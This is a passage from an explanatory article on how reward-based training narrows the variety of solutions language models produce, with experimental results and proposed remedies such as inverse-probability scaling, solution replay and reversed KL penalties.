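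A separate test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the comparison more directly. In 512 attempts at each of 32 third-level Python problems, the model found an average of 1.34 of about 355 solution modes. It did better on PantryPlan, finding between 5 and 7 of about 16 or 17. On third-level Graph problems, all 1,024 of its answers in the main test were correct, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If it had used all the known colourings equally often, about 19% of pairs would have been identical.

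A model can be highly accurate without this much concentration, and a model with low accuracy can still show it. D'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of the frontier models to compare, so the conclusion that training by reward caused the narrowing rests on the experiments with small models.

The results also depend on the prompt and the model's settings. The MathIR prompts included guidance on the order of operations. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed it, GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly one more solution mode in every eight correct answers on the two harder levels. Switching off explicit reasoning raised pairwise diversity from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had mixed effects. At the highest temperature, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off found more solution modes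 but was less often correct. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% when the temperature rose from 1 to 1.5.

### Changing the reward to keep several answers

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its probability, which training estimates from how often the answer appears in its group. This inverse-probability scaling cancels the advantage of being common. The log-ratio of two answers now changes at the rate

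(rᵢ − rⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ) × Σ rₖ.

X and Y have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and each has a reward of 1. The rate is therefore −0.4, so Y's probability catches up with X's. Training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 0.5 each for X and Y and 0 for Z.

They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers, using Gemma-3 4B, another small model. The comparison included FlowRL, an earlier method that trains a model to match a distribution set by the rewards. All three methods used a KL penalty. The table gives the share of all valid answers that each trained model found.

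| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, though the puzzles are small and artificial. The result for causal graphs is the best of 15 settings that Sinha and colleagues tried. The worst reached 17.6%, slightly above plain GRPO. The method also helped a chemical model search for drug-like molecules. In one task, the number of different molecules scoring above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580.

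With graded rewards, inverse-probability scaling keeps a good but not best answer in regular use. If X has a reward of 1 and Y has a reward of 0.9, a maximiser must eventually give only X, whereas a model trained with this method gives X about 53% of the time and Y about 47%. However, the method has no threshold for excluding poor answers. If one answer had a reward of 1 and a hundred others had 0.1 each, the model would give one of the poor answers 91% of the time. The method suits pass-or-fail rewards better, because wrong answers then get no reward.

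GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward to work with the KL penalty. As an anchor, they pick a good answer that the reference model gives often. Other good answers get a bonus large enough to make up for being rarer. With β at 0.1, Y would need a bonus of 0.1 × log(5/3), or about 0.05, to become as likely as X. They report more variety without loss of quality in both language models and a chemical model.

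### Practising old answers

A method that changes the rewards of new answers can't help an answer that has stopped appearing. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore store one example of each solution mode that the model finds for a training problem, up to 16. At regular intervals, they train the model to reproduce the stored examples, giving each the same weight. For the smallest model, they added this replay to Dr. GRPO and got these averages over the five tasks:

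| Training | Chance of a correct answer in eight attempts | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| With replay of one solution per problem | 0.71 | 0.218 |
| With replay of up to 16 solutions per problem | 0.80 | 0.372 |

Storing a single solution gave more than half of the gain in diversity, so part of the benefit comes simply from retaining past successes. The gain was smaller, at 0.13, in the model with 3 billion parameters. Replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found.

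The test problems were new to the model, so it could not recite memorised answers. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell from 0.875 to 0.767 with Dr. GRPO and was 0.850 with replay. On a small set of human-written programming problems, replay raised the share of correct training answers by only 1.4 percentage points.

Several rival methods reward variety within each group of new answers. GAPO, the best of them on average, raised pairwise diversity by 0.23 over Dr. GRPO, while replay combined with MaxRL raised it by 0.32. But GAPO did better than replay on PantryPlan.

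The results with a strong KL penalty fit the account of GX-Chen and colleagues. On PantryPlan, the untrained model's outputs were already highly varied (D = 0.91), and the penalty preserved this variety (D = 0.93) with slightly higher accuracy than replay. On MathIR, a penalty of the same strength kept a little more variety than replay did, but the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts was only 0.21, compared with 0.82 for replay.

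### Measuring distance the other way

The usual KL penalty costs a model little when it drops an answer that the reference model often gave. Li and colleagues reverse the comparison, using

KL(ref, p) = Σ ref(y) log[ref(y)/p(y)],

which becomes very large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gave. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically. They apply these penalties only to problems that the original model nearly always solved, and leave the model free to explore on the others.

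The model could answer 72.4% of the database questions in at least one of 16 attempts with Jensen–Shannon, 71.8% with the usual KL penalty and 67.7% with GRPO. The choice between the two divergences made little difference there, but it mattered more on mathematics, which had not been part of this training. The average mathematics score over several attempts was 60.4 for the original model, 52.4 after GRPO, 48.5 with the usual penalty, 61.0 with the reversed penalty and 60.2 with Jensen–Shannon.

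These scores show that the models could still solve problems, but not how many different solutions they used for each one. GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that reversing the KL penalty does not by itself spread probability over all the good answers. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, whichever direction of the penalty is used. So Li and colleagues' better results must come from how training approaches that ideal or from which problems the penalty applies to.

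Most of these remedies replace one kind of pressure with another. A pass-or-fail reward permits any mixture of correct answers, but inverse-probability scaling targets a particular mixture, and the replay penalty is lowest when the model gives all the stored solutions equally often. As with the agents on the grids, each answer may be permissible without being required on a single attempt, but the training favours some mixtures of answers over others.

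### What a model uses and what it would accept

A model that always gives one answer may still judge others acceptable. ModeBench records the answers that models produce, not their assessments of other answers, so its results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would accept every one of six valid graph colourings it was shown. Most ModeBench prompts call for exactly one final answer, and each attempt starts without memory of earlier ones, so a model has no particular reason to vary its answers.

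A direct test would have to measure a model's judgements separately from its choices. Researchers could show it a set of options with known values, ask which it may take and which it must take, and then let it choose many times. If it called several options permissible but always took the best, its stated rule would be less strict than its behaviour. Even then, its statements might repeat what people usually say about permission without describing how it selects its answers.

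Rewording the MathIR prompts showed that some frontier models can produce solutions they seldom use. For small models, d'Aliberti and colleagues removed one option from a problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers a model had already given still worked. Among sets of four correct answers to Graph problems, the share with at least one that still worked was about 20 percentage points higher after training with replay than after plain Dr. GRPO. On MathIR, where even models trained with replay had little variety, the difference was close to zero.

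If none of a model's first eight answers survived the alteration to a problem, it got up to eight more attempts. After these attempts, the smallest model's solve rate on the altered Graph problems was 68 percentage points higher when it had been trained with replay than with plain Dr. GRPO. A maximiser indifferent among several tied answers would switch to another when its usual one was no longer available. The model trained with plain Dr. GRPO often failed to do so, although its reward had never favoured one correct answer over another.
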